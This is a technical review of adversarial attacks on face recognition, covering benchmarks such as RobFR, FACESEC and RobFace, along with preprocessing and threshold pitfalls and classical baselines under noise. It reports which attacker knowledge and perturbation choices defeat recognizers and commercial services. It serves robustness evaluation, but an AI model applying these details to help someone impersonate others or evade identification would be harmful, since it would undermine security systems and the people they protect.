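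The matcher may not be the only obstacle. Many systems also check that a live person is in front of the camera, and an impersonator has to pass every stage:

success against the whole system = share of faces acquired × share of those that pass the liveness check × share of those that match

If the liveness check in this example stopped 90% of the acquired faces, and the other 10% matched at the same rate as before, success would fall from 42% to 4.2%. Most published tests leave such checks out. Wang and colleagues describe the usual laboratory test, in which researchers photograph people wearing printed glasses, stickers or masks and give the pictures to a recognizer. They cite 26 papers for tests of this kind but only four for tests on complete systems, such as phones and a payment app.

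### What RobFR found

*RobFR*, published in 2020 and revised in 2021, was an unusually broad test for its time. It covers 15 ordinary recognizers, nine defended ones, and two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent. It crops the faces before attacking them and sets each system's threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

The table shows the median smallest perturbation for five of the ordinary recognizers under white-box attack. The one-step attack calculates only once which way to change the pixels, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches repeatedly for the smallest change that works. Sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel value, in grey levels out of 255, calculated as the ℓ2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of pixel values.

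| Recognizer | Dodging, one-step | Dodging, Carlini-Wagner | Impersonation, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| FaceNet | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50 | 1.53 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| CosFace-IR | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.12 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Across all 15 models, the median perturbation needed for the Carlini-Wagner attack to succeed ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 grey levels for dodging and from 0.39 to 0.71 for impersonation. Changes far too small to see were therefore enough to fool each model on half of the image pairs. High accuracy on clean images gave little protection. ArcFace was 99.5% accurate but had a dodging median of 0.79, and SphereFace was 98.2% accurate with a median of 0.56.

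*RobFR* concludes that impersonation is harder than dodging, but under the Carlini-Wagner attack, impersonation needed a smaller change to the image than dodging did on 14 of the 15 models. The thresholds may partly explain this, since a threshold chosen for best accuracy is usually looser than one chosen to limit false matches.

The norm also affected how well a defence seemed to work. One model had been trained on attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels. Against a repeated-step ℓ∞ attack, the median perturbation needed for dodging was 10.34 grey levels, nearly six times that of the best ordinary model. Under the ℓ2 norm, its median was only 2.6 times as large as the best ordinary model's.

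The testers ran black-box attacks on the commercial services with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. They computed the perturbations on four public recognizers and sent the perturbed images to each service. Microsoft's service made the wrong decision on 76.7% of the dodging attempts and 65.0% of the impersonation attempts. Tencent's service was more resistant. These figures are dated, since both companies have had years to replace their models. They also depend on the decision threshold, which a customer could have set differently.

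Researchers have since made the tests more realistic in some respects, by putting printed attacks in front of real phones and, in some cases, setting the threshold at a fixed false match rate. The main result for ordinary recognizers still holds, because attackers with full knowledge of a system still defeat nearly all recognizers that lack defences.

### Separating what the attacker knows

"Black-box" can mean that the attacker knows nothing or lacks only one piece of information. *FACESEC*, by Tong, Chen and colleagues, tests these cases separately. Its framework describes an attack by the kind of perturbation, the attacker's knowledge and goal, and whether the attacker can make a new perturbation for each photograph or must use one for several.

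The attacker had the target's training photographs, the design of its neural network, both, or neither. If he lacked the design, he used a combination of four other networks as a substitute. If he lacked the photographs, he trained the substitute on different ones.

The table gives the success rates of dodging attacks, averaged here over five recognizers that chose among 100 known people. The whole-image attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels. The other attacks could change pixels by any amount, but only within the area of simulated glasses, stickers or a face mask.

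| Kind of change | Knows nothing | Knows training photographs | Knows network design | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Glasses | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |
| Average | 29% | 33% | 63% | 98% |

A company that tested only stickers made without inside knowledge would report that its system resisted 98% of attacks. Inside knowledge made the most difference against FaceNet, where stickers succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker had none, 92% when the attacker knew the design, and 100% when the attacker knew more than the design.

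Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing a recognizer's design helps an attacker much more than having its training data. The experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because an attacker without the training photographs still had other photographs of the same 100 people. The recognizers also started as public, pretrained models. If a substitute of the same design started from the same public model, the attacker knew many of the target's original parameters too. A vendor who builds on a public model should therefore assume that attackers have a close copy of the product.

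Reusing a perturbation made most attacks much weaker. Against the largest ArcFace network, glasses made for one photograph succeeded 98% of the time, but a glasses pattern shared by 20 photographs succeeded only 2% of the time. For face masks, the rates were 99% and 67%. Attackers who wanted to share one printed design would therefore do much better with a mask, at least in simulation.

Tong and colleagues also tested recognizers that compare two embeddings, as most face recognition products do. They set the match threshold for an FMR of 0.1%. In six of eight comparisons, attackers who knew nothing about the recognizer did better against these than against the recognizers in the table. Both exceptions were whole-image attacks.

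### Random and adversarial changes of equal size

The whole-image attack above could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. If it changes every value by the full 8 levels, its ℓ2 norm is about 6.1, the same as Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255. People would barely notice either, and ordinary recognizers handle the noise easily.

The √n gap between random and adversarial changes also appears in the similarity score. For small changes, the score moves by about g · δ, where g lists how strongly the score responds to each pixel value. The two kinds of change then have these effects:

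typical shift from Gaussian noise = σ‖g‖₂

largest shift from a change of the same ℓ2 norm = σ√n‖g‖₂

The ratio of the two is again √n, or 194 for a 112×112 colour crop. If the noise typically shifts a score by 0.002, this approximation implies that an attack of the same length could shift it by 0.39, enough to lower a genuine pair's score from 0.60 to 0.21.

Gaussian noise isn't quite a fair control for an ℓ∞ attack. It changes about a third of the values by more than 8 levels, and the largest change is typically around 34. A fairer control adds or subtracts exactly 8 levels at random, which matches a full-budget attack in all three norms.

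For gently curved decision boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues also proved that an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as large as the one needed by an attacker who can use all n directions. If glasses cover 7% of the image and the result carried over to them, the factor would be only 3.8. Confining an attacker to a small area increases the perturbation he needs far less than making him choose directions at random. The real factor may differ because glasses cover the region around the eyes, on which recognizers rely heavily.

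Kang and colleagues found that an ArcFace model still classified 96.47% of pairs correctly under Gaussian noise with σ of about 46 grey levels. In *RobFR*, an ArcFace model failed on half of its genuine pairs after adversarial changes of 0.79 grey levels, 58 times smaller than that σ.

Ford and colleagues' formula converts an error rate under noise into a distance to the nearest error, and it roughly predicts the size of those changes. An error rate of 3.53% puts the nearest error 1.81σ away, or 0.43 grey levels per value. The accuracy of 81.22% under the strongest noise, where σ is about 97 levels, gives 0.44. The medians in *RobFR* were 0.79 for dodging and 0.64 for impersonation, both less than twice the prediction. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the formula applies to a single photograph, while these accuracies are averages over thousands of pairs, and Kang and colleagues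 probably added noise to both images in each pair.

Ford and colleagues expect adversarial and corruption robustness to go together, so they recommend corruption tests as a check on claimed defences. This advice may hold for noise even though Laugros and colleagues found no such link across a wider set of disturbances. Rotating a face or covering its mouth changes many pixel values by large amounts, so a defence that moves the nearest error one or two grey levels further away does little against these changes.

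A high error rate in a noise test is also a warning about adversarial attacks, because it means that small changes to ordinary photographs can cause errors. But a low rate is little reassurance, since a very small change chosen by an attacker can still cause an error.

### What failed attacks leave open

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack may have missed one. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which no change within the budget can produce an error.

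*RobFR* shows how high that limit can be. Under the one-step attack, dodging took a 40% larger change against ResNet50 than against ArcFace. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.79 levels for both, so ResNet50's lead came from the weakness of the one-step attack. With JPEG compression, one of the defences, the median change needed was 2.46 levels under the one-step attack, more than for any ordinary recognizer. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack it fell to 0.75, less than for several ordinary recognizers.

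Tong and colleagues describe attacks with full knowledge as giving a lower bound on robustness. That holds in relation to attackers who know less and search in the same way, but a better search could still find errors that theirs missed. A true lower bound needs a mathematical proof, or certificate, that no change up to a certain size can alter the decision. The three quantities then have a fixed order:

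certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

One kind of certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, K, which limits how fast the score can change:

|s(x + δ, r) − s(x, r)| ≤ K‖δ‖

If the score s changes by at most K per unit of change in the image, no change smaller than |s − T| / K can alter the decision at threshold T. With a score of 0.60, a threshold of 0.26 and K = 0.5 for the ℓ2 norm, this bound is 0.68, or about 0.9 grey levels per pixel value if the change is spread evenly over the image.

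Computing the Lipschitz constant K exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, as Zhang and Sun (2025) note in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, so no efficient general method is known. Numerical estimates often take minutes per photograph, and an estimate that is too low makes the safe distance too large. Other verification programs often return "unknown" for networks as large as current face recognizers. Lipschitz bounds also cover only changes measured by a norm, which leaves out a turned head or different lighting.

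Randomized smoothing redesigns a recognition system so that random noise can certify its robustness. The system makes many noisy copies of a photograph and takes a majority vote on whether they match. If each copy gives the winning answer with probability p, no change with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can reverse the vote. With σ = 8/255 and p = 95%, the vote is guaranteed to withstand changes of up to 0.07 grey levels per value, about a tenth the size of the changes that succeeded against ordinary recognizers in *RobFR*. The guarantee applies only to the voting system, so a recognizer that processes each photograph once gets no guarantee from being 95% accurate under noise. Testers also have to estimate p from a finite number of copies.

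### A reusable set of attacks

Strong attacks take hours of computing for each system, and every new version of a product needs testing again. Zhang and Sun tried to avoid repeating that computation by generating the attack images once and giving the same images to every recognizer. Their method, RobFace (unrelated to RobFR), covers eight kinds of change: perturbations limited by the ℓ2 norm, perturbations limited by the ℓ∞ norm, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose.

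One recognizer was used to produce about 100 changed versions of each of 6,000 pairs of faces. From these roughly 600,000 candidates, a program chose between 1,251 and 3,360 for each kind of change, aiming for a selection on which five recognizers would score about the same as they had under PGD, a standard white-box attack that takes many small steps within the budget. The selection was checked on recognizers that had not been used to make it.

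The linear correlation between RobFace scores and accuracy under PGD ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for several other changes. RobFace scores correlated less strongly with CLEVER, a method based on estimated Lipschitz constants, at 0.48 and 0.63 for the two norms. RobFace was 50 to 430 times faster than PGD, depending on the recognizer.

The high correlations include the five recognizers used to select the images. On the others alone, the average correlation was still 0.95. Zhang and Sun write that there were only three others, although their list of nine recognizers implies four. With three unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation above 0.95 occurs by chance about one time in ten. High correlations across eight kinds of change are unlikely to be pure chance, but they don't show that the method will work for a very different recognizer.

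Scores can also be highly correlated without being equal. Under changes in lighting, RobFace ranked the recognizers correctly but gave scores visibly different from those under PGD. RobFace is therefore better suited to comparing recognizers than to estimating how often an attack on one will succeed.

In a control experiment, Zhang and Sun replaced their adversarial glasses with randomly sampled ones, and the correlation with PGD fell from 0.90 to 0.19. Several recognizers got the same score on the random glasses even though they differed under attack.

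A developer can inflate a recognizer's score on a fixed test by training on it. Zhang and Sun did this deliberately with a recognizer that had scored 0 on glasses, and its score rose to 0.98. It then scored 0.52 on a new selection made with a different random seed. Zhang and Sun attribute the remaining gain to a real improvement, since training on attacks is a known defence. But the method draws every selection from the same pool of candidates, so the recognizer may also have benefited from having seen the same faces and similar glasses. A fresh PGD attack on the retrained recognizer would show how much of the gain was real.

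## How preprocessing and inherited thresholds change adversarial results

An attack's success rate depends on the image the recognizer receives and the threshold used to turn its score into a decision. *RobFR* attacked faces that were already cropped, so each perturbation reached the recognizer intact. A deployed system first detects, aligns and resizes the face, and each step can weaken the perturbation.

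Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect for perturbations that people add to their own photographs before posting them, to prevent recognizers from matching them. These are dodging attacks, although their purpose is privacy. Papers on such methods often report success above 90% against recognizers the attacker had no access to.

### Thirteen tests, four thresholds

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 of these methods, published between 2021 and 2026, to see what input each test gave the recognizer. Three had no released evaluation script, so their classification relies on the attack code or the paper.

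| Input to the recognizer | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph, resized | 7 |
| Box around the face, resized | 4 |
| Aligned face | 1 |
| Not documented | 1 |

Only one method, TIP-IM (2021), aligned faces. Of the seven tests that used whole photographs, one used portraits that were already aligned. The other six gave the recognizer pictures in which the face is smaller than usual and surrounded by background. Parlayıcı and colleagues know of no deployed system that gives its recognizer such pictures.

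Ten of the 13 methods used the same thresholds for four public recognizers: 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.409 for FaceNet and 0.302 for MobileFace. The earliest datable copy is in code from July 2021, which labels them as thresholds for an FMR of 1%. Seven later programs contain the same numbers to six decimal places, and none of the papers explains where they came from.

Sharing thresholds did not make the results comparable. Two papers tested the AMT-GAN method on the same collection of celebrity portraits with these thresholds, but one reported a success rate of 53.3% against IRSE50 and the other 77.0%.

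### The same files through two input paths

For their own experiment, Parlayıcı and colleagues used 1,000 portraits from FFHQ, a public collection, and the four recognizers named above. They computed each perturbation on three of the recognizers and tested it on the fourth, holding out each one in turn. The results below are averages over the four.

Every perturbed file then went through two input paths. The whole-image path shrinks the 256×256 photograph to the recognizer's input size. The aligned path detects the face and uses five landmarks to align it to a standard template. The testers used 500 other portraits to set a separate threshold for each path and recognizer, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. Since both paths received the same files, any difference in success comes from the path and its threshold.

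Dodging counted as a success if the similarity between the perturbed photograph and its clean original, sent through the same path, fell below the threshold, or if the detector missed the face.

| Attack | Whole image | Aligned face | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% | 56% |
| Allocation attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 7% |

MI-FGSM is a standard attack that takes many small steps, each partly continuing in the direction of earlier ones. It could change any pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. The allocation attack, which the same researchers developed earlier, uses a neural network to decide how much each pixel may change, up to about 26 levels, and puts most of the change on the face.

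Both attacks' success rates fell more against three newer recognizers that were not used to compute the perturbations. MI-FGSM's rate fell from 40.9% on whole images to 1.9% on aligned faces, and the allocation attack's fell from 75.5% to 35.1%.

The aligned test also better predicted attack success against Face++, a commercial service. On 99 photographs perturbed with MI-FGSM, the attack succeeded 72% of the time in the whole-image test, 13% in the aligned test and 13.1% against Face++. For the allocation attack, the corresponding figures were 100%, 72% and 61.6%. Face++ uses an unknown recognizer, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

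Whole-image tests can also underestimate an attack. TIP-IM computes its perturbation on the aligned face and pastes the result back into the photograph. Its success rate rose from 17.8% on whole images to 42.9% on aligned faces. In a comparison of four methods on 300 photographs, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points on whole images but was within the range of the other three on aligned faces. Someone choosing a privacy tool from the whole-image results could have wrongly rejected it.

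### Why alignment weakens a perturbation

An obvious explanation is that cropping removes part of the perturbation. To check this, Parlayıcı and colleagues converted the whole-image path into the aligned path one step at a time, using 300 photographs, and recorded how success changed at each step.

| Step added | Allocation attack | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to the region that alignment keeps | −0.4 points | −4.7 points |
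| Resample that region at the aligned scale | −9.5 | −26.6 |
| Rotate the face | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Use landmarks found on the perturbed photograph | +3.8 | +1.8 |
| Total | −6.6 | −30.9 |

Most of the loss comes from resampling. Cropping causes little of it, even though the aligned face covers only 61% of the photograph. The whole-image path shrinks 256 pixels to 112, while the aligned path shrinks about 199 pixels to 112. The aligned face therefore reaches the recognizer 1.28 times larger, and the software calculates its pixels from different positions in the original.

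The last step helps the attacker because the perturbations moved the detected landmarks by 2.56 pixels on average, which left the face slightly misaligned and harder to match.

The contributions depend somewhat on the order of the steps, and each step had its own threshold, so each row also includes the effect of resetting the threshold. Resampling still clearly dominates, and a separate experiment supports this. The testers kept the whole-image path but shifted its sampling positions by half an output pixel, or 1.14 pixels in the original image. MI-FGSM's success rate against IR152 fell from 66.0% to 10.5%, while the allocation attack lost at most 3.5 points against any recognizer.

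MI-FGSM produces a fine-grained perturbation that seems to work only if the software samples the photograph at almost exactly the expected positions. When the testers forced MI-FGSM to use a coarser pattern, a half-pixel shift hardly affected the attack, but it was still somewhat less successful when the face changed size.

This sensitivity can also make an attack seem to transfer better than it does. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace all take 112×112 inputs, so in a whole-image test they sample a photograph at the same positions. A perturbation computed on two of them may fool the third partly for that reason.

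### Thresholds from another input path

The inherited thresholds cause a separate error, much as thresholds frozen on clean images do in a noise test. For each path, the table gives the thresholds that would produce a 1% FMR and the FMR that the inherited thresholds produce.

| Recognizer | Inherited threshold | Correct, aligned | Correct, whole image | FMR of inherited, aligned | FMR of inherited, whole image |
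|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Whole photographs of different people get higher similarity scores than their aligned faces, probably because the photographs share framing and background. The inherited thresholds are therefore too low for whole images. For FaceNet, they are also too low for aligned faces, so the choice between whole images and aligned faces explains little of its error.

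FFHQ has no identity labels, so Parlayıcı and colleagues had to assume that any two portraits showed different people. When they repeated the measurement on 500 celebrities with known identities, the inherited thresholds gave FMRs of 1.5–8.9% on whole images and 0.5–2.0% on aligned faces.

A threshold that is too low makes dodging harder and impersonation easier, so the published tests understate dodging and overstate impersonation. When Parlayıcı and colleagues rescored AMT-GAN's impersonation attacks on whole images with correct thresholds, using the same files and input path, the success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

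That fall is far larger than the excess FMR on clean pairs. An attack raises many impostor scores towards the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can reverse many decisions.

Wrong thresholds can also make alignment appear to affect results. When the testers aligned the faces, AMT-GAN's success rate seemed to fall by 12.8 points under the inherited thresholds, but the fall was 1.3 points under correct ones, with a confidence interval that included zero. For DiffAM, another impersonation method, the success rate rose by 8.1 points after alignment, almost entirely because of MobileFace. The study shows that feeding in whole images distorts dodging results, but not that it distorts impersonation results.

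The DiffAM evidence is weaker than the AMT-GAN evidence. With the inherited thresholds, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a success rate of only 31.6% using DiffAM's released code, while the original paper reported 75.79%. They could explain only a small part of the gap.

### A comparison in which the threshold cancels

If researchers disagree about the right thresholds, they will also disagree about how much success an attack loses through alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues avoid this by comparing similarity scores directly. For a perturbed photograph on input path P, let s_P be its similarity to the clean original and T_P the threshold. The margin by which dodging succeeds is

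m_P = T_P − s_P

Moving the photograph from the whole-image path to the aligned one changes the margin by

Δm = (T_aligned − T_whole) − (s_aligned − s_whole)

An unperturbed photograph is identical to its clean original, so its similarity is 1 on both paths. Its margin still changes, by T_aligned − T_whole. Subtracting this change leaves the part due to the perturbation, the paired cosine shift:

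Δcos = s_whole − s_aligned

Suppose a perturbed photograph has a similarity of 0.15 on the whole-image path, where the threshold is 0.20, and 0.30 on the aligned path, where the threshold is 0.18. The margin, which is the threshold minus the similarity, changes from 0.05 to −0.12, a difference of −0.17. The change in threshold accounts for −0.02 of this, leaving a shift of −0.15. A negative shift means the whole-image test overstated the attack's effect.

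The algebra is simple, and Parlayıcı and colleagues don't claim that subtracting two cosines is new. The advantage shows when they vary the perturbation budget. These results are for MI-FGSM on 300 photographs:

| Budget, grey levels | Success on whole images | Change after alignment | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | −11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 | −0.037 |
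| 21 | 84.5% | −20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 | −0.028 |

The loss of success varies by a factor of 8.2 and the cosine shift by only 1.34, because a success rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold. At a budget of 8 levels, almost no photographs dodge recognition in the first place, so few can stop doing so. At 32 levels, most score so far below the threshold that a small rise in similarity doesn't lift them above it.

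If the scores follow a normal distribution, raising them all by 0.6 standard deviations cuts a success rate from 50% to 27%, but from 97% only to 90%, and from 3% to 0.7%. The loss in percentage points therefore depends on the original success rate. Dividing the loss by that rate doesn't remove the dependence. In the budget sweep, the relative loss falls from 82% at the smallest budget to 5% at the largest.

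The paired cosine shift measures how much an input path changes a test result, but a buyer can't judge security from it. A rise in similarity from 0.10 to 0.20 changes the decision at a threshold of 0.15 but not at 0.30. Averaged over the four recognizers, the allocation attack has a shift of −0.013, yet it succeeds 86.0% of the time on aligned faces.

Averaging across recognizers can also hide opposite results. The allocation attack's shift is between −0.030 and −0.099 on three recognizers but +0.136 on MobileFace. The whole-image path raises MobileFace's impostor scores far more than those of the others, which may limit how far an attack can lower the similarity there. Adjusting for this removes about half of the difference. A cosine shift is easiest to interpret when the scores have a similar distribution on both paths, and MobileFace's scores do not.

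### How far the results hold

The study is a recent preprint with no known independent replication. The same researchers created the allocation attack, although their correction lowers that attack's success. Some of the figures depend on easily missed details such as pixel scaling. In the files behind the main result, FaceNet was given wrongly scaled pixel values when it was used to help compute the perturbations. With the proper scaling, alignment removed 36% of MI-FGSM's success instead of 56%.

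The allocation attack's average shift is small, and its sign depends on the choice of landmarks. It is −0.013 with landmarks from the clean photograph and +0.006 with landmarks from the perturbed one, although the supplement says that no sign changes. Claims about MI-FGSM and TIP-IM are safer because their shifts are much larger.

Comparing a perturbed photograph with its clean original is also unlike normal use, where the gallery holds other pictures of the person. Parlayıcı and colleagues instead compared perturbed photographs of 142 celebrities with one to nine other photographs of the same person, and counted an attack as successful only if none of them matched. Dodging was much easier in this test. MI-FGSM succeeded 92.1% of the time on whole images and about 65% on aligned faces, compared with 74.7% and 37% against the clean original, so alignment still reduced its success. Some of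 these successes may be ordinary false non-matches, since two photographs of one person can differ a good deal without any perturbation.

For a security claim, the most important limit is that an attacker can account for alignment. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in computing the perturbations, MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned faces rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, and the allocation attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%. Against Face++, MI-FGSM's rose from 13.1% to 56.6%. A vendor who tested only perturbations made for whole images would have mistaken the effect of a resizing mismatch for robustness.

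### Independent evidence on detectors and resizing

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the face detector in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They perturbed 3,000 portraits of 300 celebrities with three dodging attacks. The attacker had full knowledge of the ArcFace recognizer but not of the preprocessing. The table gives success rates for the LowKey attack with three of the seven detectors.

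| Detector used to make the perturbation | System uses MTCNN | System uses Dlib | System uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| Dlib | 53% | 100% | 23% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Across all seven detectors, the largest fall was from 100% to 22%. Detectors draw different boxes around the same face, so a perturbation made for one crop may fit another badly. However, overlap between the crops explained only about 15% of the variation in the size of the fall in the cases that Croft and colleagues analysed.

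Thresholds probably account for part of these differences too. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, at an FMR of 5%. Perturbations made with MTCNN left photographs more similar to their originals in the Dlib system (0.56) than in the OpenCV system (0.39), yet dodging succeeded more often with Dlib. The same pattern holds for similarity to other photographs of the person. The most likely explanation is that the Dlib system had a higher threshold, which makes dodging easier. From the success rates alone, a reader would conclude that the perturbations survived Dlib's crop better than OpenCV's, but the similarity scores indicate the opposite.

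In the main experiment, Croft and colleagues kept the face box found on the clean photograph. When they ran MTCNN again on the perturbed photographs, the box moved slightly and LowKey became weaker, with average similarity rising from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attacker and the system used the same detector. In the stepwise experiment above, moving the landmarks had helped the attacker. The two results are compatible because moving the crop weakens a perturbation tuned to it, but a perturbation made for the whole photograph doesn't depend on a particular crop.

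Changing the resizing method had little effect on attack success. This fits the evidence on resampling, since the test kept the region and scale the same. Croft and colleagues did not vary alignment. Alignment moves every face to the same template, which may remove much of the difference between detectors. When Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace in their aligned path, the allocation attack's success fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%.

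Preprocessing matters less in some other tests. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, attacked general image classifiers with 5,000 pictures that all the models had originally classified correctly. Average accuracy under a basic attack was 86.16% without each model's usual resizing and cropping and 87.79% with them, so skipping those steps raised the attack's success rate from 12.2% to 13.8%. This effect was far smaller than the one for MI-FGSM on faces. No fixed correction can make an old test result accurate, so a tester has to run the perturbed files through the preprocessing of the system in question.

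## Baseline recognizers, control conditions and defences

An accuracy of 84% under noise may be good or bad, depending on what it is compared with. A test report needs three kinds of baseline, and a weak baseline of any kind makes a product look better than it is. Testing a second recognizer on the same images shows whether the result is due to the product or to the difficulty of the test. A control condition, such as clean images or guessing, shows how much of the error rate comes from the noise. If the product includes a defence, testing the same recognizer without it shows what the defence adds.

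### Classical recognizers

Three older methods still serve as baselines, partly because free software includes them. Eigenfaces, from around 1990, treats an image as a long list of pixel values. The software subtracts the average face ψ from the training images and finds the K directions u₁ to u_K in which those images vary most. It then describes a new face x by K weights:

w_k = u_k · (x − ψ)

Two faces count as similar if their weights are close. Random noise changes these weights little. Each direction has length 1, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ typically moves the K weights by a total of about σ√K, while it moves an image of n pixels by about σ√n. With 50 weights and 10,000 pixels, the weights move by about 7σ and the image by about 100σ. A turned head or a lamp on one side changes many pixels in a coordinated way, so it disturbs the weights much more.

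Fisherfaces, from the 1990s, also uses the names attached to the training images. It looks for directions w with a high value of

J(w) = (wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w)

S_B measures how much the average faces of different people differ, and S_W measures how much pictures of the same person differ. For 40 people, the method finds at most 39 useful directions. If all the training images are clean, S_W doesn't include variation caused by noise, so the method may pick directions that are very sensitive to it.

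Local binary pattern histograms, used for faces since the 2000s, compare each pixel with its eight neighbours. The software writes 1 for a neighbour at least as bright as the pixel and 0 for a darker one, which gives a code of eight digits. It then divides the face into a grid, counts the codes in each cell and compares the counts. Brightening the whole picture leaves the codes unchanged, but noise easily alters them. If a neighbour is d grey levels brighter than the pixel, Gaussian noise reverses their order with probability

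Φ(−d / (σ√2))

Local binary patterns record whether each neighbouring pixel is brighter than the centre pixel. If the two pixels differ by d = 5 grey levels and each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 10, the noise reverses the comparison with probability 36%. Outperforming local binary patterns under noise therefore means outperforming a baseline with a known weakness to noise.

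### Why 40 known people are not enough

A closed-set classifier computes a score for each person it was trained on and returns the name with the highest score, so it can't reject a face as unknown. An embedding matcher returns a name only if the highest score reaches a threshold. The classical methods can work either way, because they all produce distances between faces.

Some classifiers report a probability for each known person, but these probabilities add up to 100%, so a stranger's face can still get a high probability of being one of them.

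The invented noisy scores from the section on error rates show how much the decision rule matters.

| Gallery and decision rule | Known people named correctly | Strangers given a name |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people, always names someone | 73% | 100% |
| 1,000 people, always names someone | 47% | 100% |
| 40 people, threshold set to accept 1% of strangers | 41% | 1% |

This recognizer would score 73% on a closed-set test of 40 people. If it controlled a door that must keep strangers out, it would admit 41% of the people it should. The closed-set test can't measure this difference because it includes no strangers.

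### Three experiments from 2016 to 2019

In *Max-C and Min-D Projection Autoassociative Fuzzy Morphological Memories*, dos Santos and Valle (2019) used the AT&T database, which has ten frontal photographs of each of 40 people. They trained closed-set classifiers on the first five photographs of each person and corrupted the other five with salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise or motion blur. The strongest Gaussian noise had a σ of about 180 grey levels, nearly twice that of level 5 in LFW-C.

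Some of the classifiers worked directly on pixels. Sparse representation rebuilds a face from a few training images, and FSSP(1) is a related method. Dos Santos and Valle's associative memory stores each person's images and matches a new image to the person whose stored images best reproduce it. Others used embeddings from a ResNet, a deep network, in a free software package. The table gives accuracy on clean images from AT&T and the Georgia Tech database, with five training images per person. The Georgia Tech database has 50 people and more varied poses and lighting than AT&T.

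| Classifier | AT&T, clean | Georgia Tech, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse representation | 93.0% | 62.4% |
| FSSP(1) | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| Associative memory on pixels | 95.0% | 59.0% |
| ResNet | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Associative memory on ResNet embeddings | 96.5% | 96.0% |

The ranking reversed on corrupted AT&T images, where the ResNet-based classifiers had the worst recognition rates. The best performers were generally FSSP(1) and the pixel-based memory under salt-and-pepper noise, FSSP(1) and sparse representation under Gaussian noise, and the pixel-based memory under blur. Dos Santos and Valle report the rates for noisy images only as curves.

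The pixel-based methods' success on AT&T probably depends on its uniform portraits, since on Georgia Tech they failed on more than a third of the clean photographs. The results therefore do not show that older methods suit noisy cameras better. The pixel-based methods also used images shrunk to 28×23 pixels, a quarter of the original width and height. If dos Santos and Valle added the noise before shrinking the images, averaging each 4×4 block of pixels would have cut σ to a quarter for these methods, while the ResNet apparently received the noise at full strength. Testing the ResNet on images shrunk in the same way would have checked this explanation. The ResNet software also normally has to detect a face before recognizing it, and dos Santos and Valle do not say how they counted any faces it missed.

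Karahan, Yıldırım and colleagues (2016) used a much larger gallery in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* They matched 3,143 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild against a gallery of 4,249 people with one clean picture each, which included everyone in the photographs. On clean photographs, the rank-1 rates of three early deep networks were 77.1% for GoogLeNet, 70.1% for VGG-Face and 51.8% for AlexNet. At the strongest noise (σ of 50 grey levels for Gaussian noise), all three rates were below 6%.

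Guessing would find the right person 0.02% of the time, so a rate of 6% would be about 250 times better than chance but still useless for naming a suspect. GoogLeNet and AlexNet lost accuracy faster than VGG-Face as Gaussian noise grew, but Karahan and colleagues had trained those two on different photographs from those used to train VGG-Face, so the training data may explain the difference just as well as the design does.

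Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, removed that uncertainty by training four networks from scratch on the same 1.8 million photographs. They tested verification on 6,000 balanced pairs, degrading one image in each. VGG-Face again withstood noise best, followed by AlexNet and SqueezeNet, then GoogLeNet. They chose a new threshold for each tenth of the data, so their accuracies do not show how a system with a fixed threshold would have performed.

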